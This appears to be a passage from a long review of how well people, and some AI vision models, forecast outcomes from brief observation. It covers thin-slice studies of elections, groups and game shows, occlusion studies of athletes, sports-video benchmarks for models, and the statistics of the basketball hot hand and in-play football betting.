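Twenty minutes of a lesson therefore probably contains some information about how much pupils will gain, and the 2011 judges seem to have failed at least partly because they didn't use it. Why RATE's raters did better is unclear, since they also had training, discussion and more viewing time than someone watching a short clip.

### Governors on silent video

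An election result is a count of opinions, which makes it more like a student rating than a test score. In *Thin-Slice Forecasts of Gubernatorial Elections*, Benjamin and Shapiro (2009) showed 264 students, nearly all from Harvard, ten-second silent clips of the two main candidates in past elections for US state governor. Both clips came from the same televised debate, so the lighting and staging matched. The students guessed who had won and could earn an extra dollar for being right. The researchers excluded forecasts by anyone who recognised a candidate.

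On average across 58 elections, 58% of the students picked the winner, with a standard error of about 2 points, so any one student had only a small edge over chance. The students' combined forecasts were more useful, because the share who expected the Democrat to win correlated at .46 with the Democrat's share of the vote.

Benjamin and Shapiro compared this with other predictors by calculating how much of the variation in vote share each explained in elections left out of the fitting. A negative figure means the predictor did worse than forecasting the average.

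| Predictor | Variation explained in left-out elections |
|---|---|
| Students' forecasts from silent clips | about 19% |
| Growth in state income | 2% |
| Growth in state income and change in unemployment | 0% |
| Whether a candidate was the sitting governor | 23% |
| Difference in campaign spending | 33% |
| Incumbency, spending and past vote shares together | 36% |

None of the economic models tested, including a longer list in an appendix, got above 10%. Ten seconds of silent video therefore predicted the results better than the state of the economy did, which reflects the weakness of economic predictors in these races as much as the strength of the students' forecasts. The clips added only about 2 points to the model with all three political factors, so some of what the students saw evidently overlaps with incumbency and money.

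With the sound off, 53% of the students correctly identified the Democrat, which is not statistically different from guessing, so they were not working out the candidates' politics. Their ratings of how attractive, likeable and leader-like the candidates seemed accounted for about a third of their forecasting accuracy.

Hearing the candidates helped people identify the Democrat but not the winner. In a part of the study that covered 33 elections, 57% picked the winner from silent clips, 57% from clips muffled so that only the tone of voice came through, and 53% from clips with full sound. The share who identified the Democrat rose from 52% with silent clips to 58% with full sound, and people also became more confident about who had won. The drop in accuracy about the winner may not be real, since a test that compared elections found no significant difference, but the extra confidence was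 clearly unwarranted. Perhaps hearing about policy distracted people from the personal appeal that many voters respond to.

Benjamin and Shapiro do not claim that candidates win because of their appeal. Parties might, for example, put up more appealing candidates when they expect to win. The researchers found no link between the students' forecasts and the state's previous election results, which is evidence against that explanation but does not rule it out.

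### Results that do not depend on anyone's opinion

Brief impressions can help people forecast measured results as well as opinions. Satterstrom, Polzer and colleagues found in *Thin Slices of Workgroups* that judges can do rather well at forecasting how groups perform on a task with a right answer. The researchers filmed groups of four strangers choosing one of three candidates for a finance job. Each member had only part of the information, and the group had to pool it to find the best candidate. The clips came from the midpoint of discussions that lasted 15 minutes on average, so judges were typically forecasting seven or eight minutes ahead.

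The main tests used 12 groups in which exactly one member had favoured the best candidate beforehand. Six of these groups chose that candidate and six did not. Judges watched one clip from a successful group and one from an unsuccessful group, then said which group was more effective. They picked the successful group 74% of the time from both 60-second and 30-second clips and 62% of the time from ten-second clips, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

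These percentages rest on only 12 groups, however many judges watched them, and the result was weaker when more groups were included. When judges rated the 12 groups one at a time on a seven-point scale, they gave the successful groups 0.89 points more than the unsuccessful ones. When Satterstrom and colleagues used 31 groups, the gap fell to 0.17 points in one experiment and 0.32 in another. Yet the judges agreed with one another almost as much as before (the intraclass correlation went from .33 to .30 and .26). The larger tests used ten-second clips instead of 60-second ones, but that probably explains little of the drop, because ten-second clips produced a gap of more than a point in a further experiment.

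Sound helped here, unlike in the elections. With ten-second clips, the gap between successful and unsuccessful groups was 1.57 points with sound and pictures, 1.08 with sound alone and 0.98 with pictures alone. Satterstrom and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Tsay, in which people could pick the winners of music competitions from six seconds of silent video but not from the sound or from both together. A music jury's verdict is an opinion, like a vote. The three studies are consistent with the idea that pictures are best for forecasting opinions and that words matter more for measured results, but three studies on such different subjects cannot establish it.

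Negotiations fall somewhere in between, because the result is measurable but depends on how one person affects another. In *The Quick Win*, a doctoral dissertation, Todgham (2013) had people watch 20-second silent clips of a role-played negotiation and rate how likely each negotiator was to win. These ratings predicted the outcome for negotiators in the stronger position. For those in the weaker position, only how dominant they seemed predicted the outcome. Apparent warmth did not predict it for either side.

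### Will they share the money?

Cooperation is a harder test because the people on screen have a reason to mislead. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, used 69 episodes of a Dutch game show. At the end of each episode, two players talked to each other and then decided separately whether to share or grab a prize (median value €1,683). If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. 43% of the players shared.

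The 169 observers gave a probability that each player would share, once before the players' speeches and once after, and earned more for accurate probabilities. They estimated on average that 43% of players on the show as a whole shared, which was exactly right. Their probabilities for the particular players they watched averaged 52%, apparently because people looked more trustworthy on screen than in the abstract.

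After the speeches, observers put the probability of sharing about 7 percentage points higher for players who went on to share than for those who grabbed, so they could tell the two groups apart, but only slightly. When Belot and colleagues counted every probability above 50% as a forecast of "share" and the rest as "grab", only 52% of the forecasts were correct. Always forecasting "grab" would have been correct 57% of the time.

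Belot and colleagues argue that earlier studies made such forecasts look better than they were by choosing an easy benchmark. Suppose 70% of players cooperate and judges also forecast cooperation 70% of the time, but at random. They will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which some researchers treated as chance. But forecasting cooperation every time would be right 70% of the time. Two well-known experiments had reported accuracy 8 and 11 points above chance, but by this stricter standard their judges did no better than chance. In one of them, by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, people talked for 30 minutes before forecasting each other's choices. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) later reported a negative result.

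The game-show players who promised to share without being asked shared 73% of the time, compared with 28% of players who made no promise. Observers raised their forecasts by only about 5 points after such a promise. They seemed better at judging players who promised only because the host had asked them directly, raising their forecasts for those who told the truth and lowering them slightly for those who lied. But that finding depends on about five truthful players, so it is weak evidence so far. Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser (2022) conclude in a review that people often misjudge what personal cues reveal about cooperation.

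Evidence from *Golden Balls*, a British show with almost the same rules and larger prizes, suggests that better forecasts are possible. Nearly all its contestants said they would split the money, and 46% then tried to steal it. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) reports that viewers had only a limited ability to tell which contestants would steal, while a simple machine-learning model did significantly better.

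### How much the type of outcome explains

The type of outcome probably explains some of the difference between forecasts of student ratings and forecasts of test gains, but it is a poor general guide to how easy a forecast will be. On two-way choices, judges were right 58% of the time about elections and 62% to 74% of the time about the selected groups. If opinions were always easier to forecast, judges should have done better on the elections. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the groups were hand-picked and the elections were not, but they show that a measured result can be forecast from a brief look.

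Even in teaching, the evidence comes from comparing dissimilar studies. Ambady and Rosenthal tested a panel's averaged ratings of college and high-school teachers, while Strong and colleagues used primary-school teachers and a different set of recordings. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would score the same judges' impressions of one set of clips against both the students' ratings and the students' gains.

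Accuracy may depend more on how closely the outcome is tied to the behaviour in the clip than on whether the outcome is an opinion or a measured result. Students rate the same manner of teaching that the judge watched, and a group's discussion leads directly to its decision. A pupil's test score at the end of the year depends on months of lessons, homework and other influences that a clip cannot show. Because opinions are often closely tied to visible behaviour, they would look easier to forecast as a class even if it made no difference that they were opinions.

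Accuracy also depends on how much people conceal, since game-show players try to look trustworthy and a group solving a problem has little to hide. The question judges are asked affects accuracy too. People asked to rate a teacher overall relied on how engaged the class looked, while RATE's raters, who had to score specific parts of the lesson, judged the same Tennessee teachers more accurately.

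## Reading movement in the second before the outcome

The outcome of a free throw is closely tied to what an observer can see, because the shooter's whole contribution takes less than a second and ends when the ball leaves the hand. In faster exchanges, forecasting has practical value because a tennis player who waits to see where a serve is going may be too late to return it. Skilled athletes forecast such outcomes better than less skilled ones. The evidence that they can do so before the ball is in flight is good for some sports but surprisingly mixed for free throws.

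### Stopping the film

The main method for studying these forecasts is temporal occlusion. Researchers film an action, stop the film at set points before, at or after the moment the player releases or strikes the ball, and ask viewers what will happen next. Suppose novices pick the correct side for 50% of tennis serves when the film stops 200 milliseconds before the racket meets the ball, and for 65% when it stops at contact. They must have gained useful information from those last 200 milliseconds. If professionals already score 65% at the earlier point, the film contained useful information by then and the novices missed it.

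Comparing stopping points shows when information becomes usable, but not where on the body it is. To find where, researchers can hide an arm or a racket throughout the film and see whether accuracy drops. Kalén, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) call this spatial occlusion in *The role of domain-specific and domain-general cognitive functions and skills*. Researchers can also measure the performer's joints in each frame and look for the moment when successful and unsuccessful attempts start to differ.

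One of the first occlusion studies used tennis serves filmed from the receiver's position. Experienced players forecast the direction of the serves much more accurately than less experienced ones, according to *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition of the opponent's intentions in sailing*. Researchers have since used the method to study penalties, cricket, badminton and several other sports.

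### Twelve free throws

The best-known study of this kind, *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008), used films of 12 free throws by one professional, six that went in and six that missed. Each film lasted 1,623 milliseconds, and the ball left the shooter's hand at 781. The researchers stopped every film at ten different points, the earliest at 426 milliseconds, to make 120 clips.

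Thirty men watched all the clips in random order and answered "in", "out" or "I don't know" each time. Ten played in the Italian professional league and ten were students who had never played basketball. The other ten were five coaches and five sports journalists who no longer played but watched about as much basketball each week as the players did.

| Group | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when they chose "in" or "out" |
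|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

These figures cover all ten stopping points, including those that show the ball in flight. The players answered "I don't know" less often than the others, which alone would raise their share of right answers. But if a coin toss replaced every "I don't know", the players would still be right about 81% of the time, compared with 65% for the novices and 63% for the coaches and journalists. The coaches and journalists, who had watched basketball for years, were more willing to answer than the novices but were no more accurate.

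The differences at each stopping point show how early the players' advantage began. In the table below, "ahead" means the players gave significantly more right answers.

| Film stops at | What viewers have seen | Players against novices | Players against coaches and journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 426 ms | Part of the shooting movement | Ahead | Ahead |
| 497 and 568 ms | More of the movement | Ahead | No significant difference |
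| 639 and 710 ms | Most of the movement | Ahead | Ahead |
| 781 ms | The ball leaving the hand | Ahead | Ahead |
| 852 ms | The start of the flight | Ahead | Ahead |
| 923 and 1,207 ms | More of the flight | No significant difference | Ahead |
| 1,623 ms | The ball close to the basket | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The players were ahead of the novices at all five points before the ball left the hand. Their right answers began to outnumber their "I don't know" answers at about 568 milliseconds, roughly a fifth of a second before release. The coaches and journalists reached that stage at about 710 milliseconds and the novices at 781. Players gave wrong answers to fewer than 10% of the clips at every stopping point.

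Aglioti and colleagues also measured the shooter's joint angles. Early in the movement, the knees straightened sooner in the shots that missed. Later, the wrist was less extended in those shots, and when the ball left the hand, only the angle of the little finger still differed. The useful cues seem to have shifted from the knees to the hand during the shot, although this comes from comparing six misses with six successful shots by the same man.

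The small number of shots is a more serious problem. Every viewer saw each shot ten times, and the longest clip made the result nearly obvious. Someone who had seen that clip could recognise the shot's opening later in the session and remember how it ended. All three groups could do this, so it does not explain the players' advantage on its own. But some of that advantage could come from a better memory for basketball movements, which would not help a defender facing a new shot.

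### Later free-throw studies

A larger study did not find the early advantage. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, tested 30 college players, 28 recreational players and 30 non-athletes on clips of free throws that stopped during the shooting movement, as the ball rose, at its highest point or as it fell. Both groups of players beat the non-athletes only when they saw the ball falling. College players may lack a skill that professionals have, or the 2008 result may depend on its 12 films. Only a test of professionals on many new shots would show which explanation is right.

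Li and Feng's players also had an advantage on shots that went in. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* describes several studies with that pattern, and in one of them experts did worse than novices at forecasting their own misses. A habit of saying "in" would produce this result without any skill. A judge who says "in" before 70% of shots, at random, will be right about 70% of the made shots and 30% of the misses. Compared with someone who says "in" at random half the time, this judge will score about 20 points higher on made shots and 20 points lower on misses, even though neither can tell which shots will go in.

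A habit of favouring "in" can't explain the results of Aglioti and colleagues, because half of the shots in their study missed. Players with that habit would have been wrong about many of the misses, but the players in the study were wrong on under 4% of all clips.

### How large the expert advantage is

Experts' advantage is fairly large across sports. A meta-analysis that *Do we agree on who is playing the ball?* cites found that experts forecast actions more accurately than novices and from earlier stopping points. Kalén and colleagues pooled 142 studies of competitive athletes at different levels. On tests of decision-making skill, a broader category than anticipation, the better athletes scored 0.77 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.94. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen athlete from the better group would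 outscore one from the weaker group about 71% of the time.

The gap was only 0.39 for basic mental functions such as processing speed, and larger when the test used material from the athlete's own sport. *A comparison of perceptual anticipation in combat sports between experts and non-experts* describes an earlier review of fighting sports that found a similar pattern. Skilled athletes did better with real or simulated fight scenes, but general reaction tests gave conflicting results. Good athletes' advantage seems to come from what they have learned about their sport, with little of it due to quick reactions.

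Only 11 of the 142 studies measured later performance in the sport, so together the studies provide little evidence of whether reading opponents well makes someone a better player or results from being one.

A penalty kicker's movements appear to reveal only partly where the ball will go. *Predicting Soccer Penalty Kick Direction Using Human Action Recognition* (2025) evaluated 22 video models on the run-up and the kick. The best was right 63.9% of the time when choosing between two directions and 51.9% when choosing among three. That was more accurate than the study's baseline for human goalkeepers, but a goalkeeper cannot always wait for the best evidence and still move in time to make a save.

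### When the performer disguises the movement

Penalty takers and tennis servers, unlike free-throw shooters, have a reason to hide where the ball is going. Disguise can take two forms, which should produce different results in an occlusion test. If a server makes every serve look the same until contact, viewers should do no better than chance when the film stops before then. A feint adds a false cue, so viewers who rely on it should do worse than chance when the film stops early, then recover when the film runs long enough to show the real movement.

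Experts may cope better with feints than novices because they have seen enough of them to recognise one, or worse because they have learned to trust the cue that a feint imitates. Results from undisguised free throws cannot show which is more common, and experts' accuracy on them may overstate how well they would read an opponent who is trying to mislead them.

### Simulating the movement or recognising a pattern

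There are two main explanations for how experts do this. One is that they simulate the action with their own motor system. The brain areas that control a player's own shot also become active when the player watches someone else shoot, and on this account those areas predict where the movement will lead, much as they would for the player's own. The other is that experts have learned which visual patterns come before which outcomes, which doesn't require being able to perform the movement. The two explanations are hard to separate because most people who play a sport for years also watch a lot of it.

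Aglioti and colleagues included coaches and journalists to test whether experience of watching was enough to forecast better than novices. The group did no better than novices. However, the coaches, who made up half the group, had also played, stopping a little over nine years earlier on average, so they had experience of shooting as well as watching. The paper reports coaches and journalists together, so readers cannot tell whether the coaches did better.

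In a second experiment, people watched the films while Aglioti and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls the hand and measured how strongly the muscles twitched. A stronger twitch means the motor system is closer to acting. In players, a muscle that moves the little finger responded more to misses than to successful shots (0.43 against −0.05 in standardised units), but only when the film stopped as the ball left the hand. Novices, coaches and journalists showed no such difference.

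Aglioti and colleagues link this to the little finger, the only joint that still distinguished the shots at that moment. The timing does not quite fit, because they delivered each pulse between 100 and 400 milliseconds before the end of the film. In the 781-millisecond films, the pulse therefore came no later than 681 milliseconds, before the frame in which only the finger differed. The players' muscles may have been responding to the wrist, or to an expected miss. The effect also appeared in only one of two muscles and at only one of three stopping points.

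Motor activity alone does not make someone a good forecaster. The coaches and journalists, like the players, had stronger motor responses to basketball than to soccer, yet their forecasts were no better than the novices'. Abreu, Macaluso and colleagues (2012) found in *Action anticipation beyond the action observation network* that correct forecasts involved different brain areas in expert and novice basketball players, but that difference does not show which process produced the forecast.

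Experiments that change what people do are more informative. Science News Explores' *The brain behind the game* describes a study in which expert cricketers predicted the ball's path better when they could swing a bat, while novices did not. Aglioti and colleagues cite research in which learning to perform an unfamiliar movement made people better at recognising it by sight, even if they could not see themselves practising. Visual learning can't explain that result, but the task was recognition, not forecasting.

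There is also evidence that watching helps. Practice with films stopped before the outcome has improved forecasts by intermediate, adolescent and elite athletes, according to *Utilizing Video-Based Trainings to Improve Decision Making in High School Quarterbacks*. The research is thin, since Müller, Morris-Binelli and colleagues (2024) had only 12 training studies to pool in *Accelerating Visual Anticipation in Sport Through Temporal Occlusion Training*. The trainees already played the sport, so the films may have taught them to use motor knowledge they had.

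Video models provide a different kind of evidence because they have no body with which to simulate a kick. Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe (2025), in *Predicting Penalty Kick Direction Using Multi-Modal Deep Learning with Pose-Guided Attention*, built one that tracks the kicker's joints and uses only footage from before the foot meets the ball. The best model in the other penalty study was 63.9% accurate, which suggests that visual patterns alone can support a forecast but cannot show that people rely on them. Experts probably use both visual patterns and simulation, and probably gain something from playing that they would not gain from watching.

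### Finding a ball that isn't there

Players' bodies also show where the ball is now. In *Spot The Ball*, Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025) erased the ball from 150 still images of soccer, volleyball and basketball, laid a grid of 60 cells over each image and asked 150 people to click on the cell where the ball had been. This task involves judging the present, but it relies on some of the same cues as forecasting.

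The ball covered a little over two cells on average, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. People were right 19% of the time in soccer and 34% in basketball, where the players appear larger. Volleyball was in between. None of the four vision-language models tested (AI models that take both images and text) was right more than 17% of the time in any sport.

About 90% of the models' guesses were near a player, compared with 65% to 75% of people's guesses and 52% of the actual balls. People's written explanations drew on gaze and posture about equally, while the models' explanations drew more on posture. Having the models answer questions about gaze and posture first made their explanations mention gaze more often but did not reliably improve their accuracy. *Spot the ball* (Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with soccer images in which supplying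 pose and gaze information helped GPT-4o, though the model stayed well below human accuracy.

### Newer models

The four models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and small versions of Llama and Qwen, all far weaker than today's best. No Spot the Ball scores appear to have been published for newer models, but related tests from 2026 suggest that the gap between people and models did not close quickly. In *ActionLens* (2026), people answered 89.6% of questions about gaze correctly, while the best model, GPT-5.2, answered 47.2%.

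Another 2026 test, *ViSTR-Bench*, comes closer to temporal occlusion. Li, Liu and colleagues cut sports videos before the outcome and asked people and nearly 40 model versions, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between two answers.

| Forecast | Always giving the commoner answer | People | Best model on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball shot | 57.3% | 81.5% | 59.7% |
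| Soccer shot | 52.5% | 82.9% | 63.3% |
| Golf shot | 54.7% | 87.7% | 60.4% |
| Billiards shot | 53.3% | 77.3% | 58.7% |
| Swimming race | 50.0% | 84.7% | 66.7% |
| Direction of a fall | 58.7% | 100% | 67.4% |

Even these model scores overstate how well the models predict, because each is the best of nearly 40 on a set of 46 to 158 clips, and some model would do fairly well by luck. The human scores are also inflated, because the researchers cut each clip where a person could judge the outcome confidently and discarded clips without enough evidence. Aglioti and colleagues, by contrast, stopped every film at the same points, however little it showed. The basketball scores therefore do not mean that ordinary viewers can correctly forecast four shots in five from the shooter's movement.

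The models made little use of motion. Across all 15 tasks in the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 51.7% of the time when it saw only the last frame and 53.6% when it saw the whole video. Failing to see what is in the picture explains only part of the models' errors. In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026), six of seven models did far better on control questions about what was visible than on questions that required them to reason from it.

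Models trained on a particular sport can do much better. In *Perceiving and Predicting Dynamic Sports*, Braicu, DelPreto and colleagues (2026) trained 13 model versions on video from a tennis player's head-mounted camera. The models predicted whether the player's next stroke would be a forehand or a backhand with 98% to 99.9% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing forehand. All the video came from one expert in a single session, and the camera moved with the player's head. Reading an opponent from across the net is harder, and Braicu and colleagues did not test how well people could do the models' task.

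## Forecasting from streaks and momentum

A spectator who can't read a shooter's movement can still look at the last few shots. Many basketball fans, players and coaches believe in the hot hand, meaning that a player who has just made several shots in a row is more likely than usual to make the next one. Shooting streaks now appear to be real, at least when nobody is defending, although psychologists treated this belief as a standard example of an illusion for decades. People who bet on streaks in the best-known experiment also seem to have done slightly better than chance. But people seem to greatly overestimate how much a streak raises the chance of making the next shot.

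### Betting on the next shot

For *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) had 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams take up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which the researchers expected the player to make about half. There were no defenders, and players changed position after every shot. Before each shot, the shooter and a watching teammate bet real money on whether it would go in.

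The watching teammates' bets correlated with the outcomes at only .04 on average. In *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, Simonsohn (2020) reports a correlation of .40 between shooters making one shot and betting on the next, compared with .05 between making one shot and making the next. Gilovich and colleagues concluded that the players could not predict the shots and that there were no streaks to detect.

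Even if shots do come in streaks, people might be unable to spot a streak in time to use it, or they might spot one and overestimate its effect.

### Three coin flips

The main test for streaks compared each player's shooting percentage after three hits in a row with the same player's percentage after three misses in a row. The averages were 49% and 45%, a difference that chance could easily produce. But Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that the comparison is biased against finding streaks.

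A fair coin shows the problem. Flip it three times and, whenever a head comes up, write down the next flip. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips written down | Proportion of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average over the six sequences where the proportion is defined is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + ½ + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%, whereas most people expect 50%.

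The flips are still independent, and four of the eight in the middle column are heads. The shortfall comes from calculating a proportion for each sequence and then weighting the sequences equally. The four heads fall in only three sequences, while the four tails fall in four, so HHH, which contributes two heads, counts no more than THT, which contributes one tail.

Researchers introduce the same bias when they calculate each player's percentage after a streak and then average the players. The bias shrinks as sequences get longer but grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads after five heads in a row is 35%. A shooter who takes 100 shots with a 50% chance on each will appear, on average, to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players shot 4 points better after three hits, which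 is about 12 points above the difference expected for that shooter.

Gilovich has argued that the samples were large enough for the original conclusion to stand, but that is hard to accept when the bias is 8 points at 100 shots per player.

### How streaky shooters are

When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures separately, the average difference was 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. They also compared each player's actual sequence of hits and misses with every possible reordering of it, to see how unusual the real order was. The reordered sequences contain the same bias as the real one, so the bias doesn't affect the comparison, which gave much the same result.

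The players differed a lot. One of the men made 83% of his 30 shots after three hits and 35% of his 20 shots after three misses. Another made two of six after three hits and nine of twelve after three misses. Five of the 25 players with usable data had a statistically significant hot hand, while chance alone would produce one or two.

Miller and Sanjurjo applied the correction to other shooting experiments too, including a little-known one by Jagacinski, Newell and Isaac (1979).

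| Shooters | Shots per player | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli Olympic players | 40 | about 18 points |
| Cornell players | up to 100 | 13 points |
| 33 players in the NBA three-point contest | at least 100 | 8 points |
| Six shooters in the 1979 experiment | 540 | 7 points |
| Eight Spanish semi-professionals | more than 900 | 4 points |

Miller and Sanjurjo consider these estimates conservative. If a player is hot because of better focus or rhythm, three hits in a row are only a rough sign of it, since a player who isn't hot also makes three in a row fairly often. So some of the shots counted as "hot" are ordinary ones, which dilutes the measured effect. That argument is sound, but the estimates also get smaller as the number of shots per player rises. This may be a coincidence, because the studies with the most shots had very few shooters. Still, 13 points is probably not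 the best guess for a typical player.

Shooting percentage after three hits can be compared with shooting percentage after three misses. A judge who starts from a player's overall percentage would probably improve a forecast by less than that difference by noticing a hot streak.

The hot hand is harder to find in real games. *The Hot Hand in Actual Game Situations* (2020) reports that NBA players as a whole shot worse after making shots, although some individuals showed strong evidence of a hot hand. Defenders can pay more attention to a player who is scoring, and that player may take more difficult shots, so a real improvement in shooting may not show up in the results. Anyone testing whether the hot hand exists has to adjust for the defence's response, but a spectator forecasting the next shot doesn't, because that response affects whether the shot goes in.

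### Why useful bets can look worthless

Miller and Sanjurjo reanalyzed the Cornell bets to test whether people can use streaks to forecast. They found that players made about 7 percentage points more of their shots when the bettor had predicted a hit than when the bettor had predicted a miss, a highly significant difference. In *A Visible (Hot) Hand?* (2018), their paper on those bets, they conclude that experienced players can profit from their beliefs about the hot hand.

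Much of the apparent conflict between a gap of 7 points and a correlation of .04 comes from the difference in units. If bets and outcomes both split about evenly, a 7-point gap is equivalent to a correlation of about .07, which looks negligible even though it describes the same advantage.

Predictions can correlate only weakly with outcomes even when the observer always knows whether a shooter is hot. Joshua Miller illustrated this with an example that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog (Gelman, 2016). In the example, Bob makes 55% of his shots when he is hot and 45% when he isn't. Lisa always knows which state he is in, and predicts a hit when he is hot and a miss otherwise. In Gelman's simulation, Bob was hot for 13% of his shots, and the correlation between Lisa's predictions and the outcomes was .06.

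The exact value follows from a short formula. If *d* is the difference in hit rate between the two states, *q* the share of shots taken while hot, and *p* the overall hit rate, then

r = d × √[q(1 − q) / p(1 − p)]

Suppose Bob makes 55% of his shots when hot and 45% otherwise, and is hot 13% of the time, so he makes 46.3% overall. The correlation between Lisa's predictions and his shots is then 0.067, even if she always knows when he is hot. If he were hot half the time, it would be only 0.10. The correlation is low because the result of a single shot is a poor measure of the chance of making it. Bob misses 45% of his shots when hot, and each of those misses counts against Lisa even though she was right about his state.

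A test on 100 shots would rarely detect a correlation that small. The standard error is about 0.10, so the observed correlation would have to reach roughly 0.20 to be significant. Lisa would get a significant result about one time in ten, and she would need around 1,700 shots to have an 80% chance of one. Gilovich and colleagues tested each bettor separately, while Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bettors, which gave them bets on about 2,500 shots.

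The bets are still not very informative about any one shot. Suppose half the bets were on a hit and the players made 47% of their shots overall. A judge who turned the bets into perfectly calibrated forecasts would forecast a 50.5% chance of a hit when the bet was on a hit and 43.5% when it was on a miss. That judge's Brier score would be 0.248, against 0.249 for forecasting 47% every time. The edge matters more in repeated decisions, such as which teammate should get the ball. Miller and Sanjurjo compare the 7-point difference to the gap between a slightly above-average NBA three-point shooter and an elite one.

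The bets also don't show whether the bettors noticed a change in the shooter's rhythm or movement or just kept count of recent shots. According to a comment under Gelman's post, a crude rule of betting on the hot hand would have beaten random guessing too.

### Which shooters get hot

Teammates may also know which players are prone to streaks. In *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2014), eight Spanish semi-professionals took 300 shots per session, in two phases six months apart. Unlike the Cornell players, they did not bet on their own shots or move after each one. Without having watched the experiment, players also ranked their teammates by how much they expected each one's shooting percentage to rise after three hits in a row.

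Higher rankings went with larger increases, with an average correlation of .60. The journal version, published a decade later (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2024), also reports that expert observers could predict which shooters get the hottest.

This forecast differs from the Cornell bettors' because it identifies which players tend to go on streaks, not whether a given player is on one now. The judges also drew on their experience of playing together rather than on brief observation. With only eight shooters, one or two conspicuous cases could account for much of the agreement. At least one player was such a case, having a hot hand in nearly all of six sessions.

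Guy Molyneux, whose objections Gelman (2017) published, accepted that a few players may sometimes get very hot. But he had seen no evidence that anyone in any sport could identify a true hot hand as it happens, or pick out the athletes who consistently have one. The teammates' rankings are some evidence that people can pick out those athletes. The Cornell bets are weaker evidence that people can identify a hot hand as it happens, because they were made in a gym without defenders and the advantage was small.

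### Expecting too much from a streak

Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, accepts the bias that Miller and Sanjurjo found and calls the discovery brilliant, but still thinks the hot hand fallacy is real, defining it as overestimating the effect. Gilovich, who saw a draft of Simonsohn's article, agreed that the psychologically interesting question is whether people overestimate it. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), another post on Gelman's blog, also accepts the 1985 evidence that they do, but rejects the claim that there is no hot hand.

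Simonsohn's cleaner evidence comes from free throws. People in the 1985 study expected a player who makes 70% of free throws to make 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss, a difference of 8 percentage points. Later studies with much more data found an actual difference of 0 to 2 points. The coin-flip bias can't explain the gap, because the researchers analyzed free throws in pairs, so each comparison involves only one earlier shot. Miller and Sanjurjo object that few fans would call one made free throw a hot hand. Simonsohn replies that this makes the test conservative, since people expected streakiness even where there was little reason to.

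His other evidence is the .40 correlation between the Cornell shooters' bets and their previous shot. To show how strong that is, he simulated an impossible player who shoots 37.6% after a miss, the lowest rate in the NBA that season, and improves with each hit until he reaches the league's best rate, 74.2%, after three in a row. That player's consecutive shots correlated at only .17. Israeli Olympic players showed the same pattern as the Cornell players. Their last shot correlated at .45 with the next prediction and .06 with the next result.

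Miller and Sanjurjo reasonably argue that the bets reveal very little about what probabilities the players had in mind. A shooter who always bets on the likelier outcome, and who believes that a hit raises the chance of the next one from 49.9% to 50.1%, will bet on a hit after every hit and on a miss after every miss. His bets will correlate perfectly with his previous shot, although he believes in almost no hot hand. Simonsohn answers that people rarely bet so mechanically, and that the link was just as strong for players who made far fewer than half their shots. The shooters therefore probably overreacted, but the correlation doesn't show by how much. The free-throw answers can be used to measure the size of the overreaction because people gave percentages, although they answered a survey and earned nothing for accuracy.

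Overestimating a real effect can be worse than ignoring it. Simonsohn gives the example of a player who makes 45% of his three-point shots in general and 50% after making two in a row, while fans believe he makes 60% after two in a row. A wrong probability worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the error. Someone who ignores the streak and says 45% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected score. A fan who says 60% adds 0.10², or 0.01, four times as much. So the Cornell bettors could beat guessing just by betting in the right direction, but they might still have done badly if asked for probabilities.

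### Betting on the team that has just equalised

Football betting offers a test with far more money at stake. *Gambling on Momentum* (Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues, 2022) uses a large bookmaker's second-by-second records of in-play betting (betting while a match is under way). The records cover all 612 matches in two seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top league.

Ötting and colleagues focused on goals that made the score 1–1. The teams are then level, as they were at kick-off, but the one that has just scored seems to have the momentum. The researchers excluded equalisers from the 85th minute onwards, when little betting remains, which left 212 matches.

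In the minute after the goal, an average of 47% of the money went on the equalising team to win and 37% on the team that had just conceded. The equalising team attracted more even though it was usually the weaker side before the match. The pattern held for favourites and outsiders alike:

| Pre-match status of the team | Share of stakes if it had just equalised | Share of stakes if it had just conceded |
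|---|---|---|
| Strong favourite | 78% | 59% |
| Moderate favourite | 54% | 42% |
| Moderate outsider | 43% | 25% |
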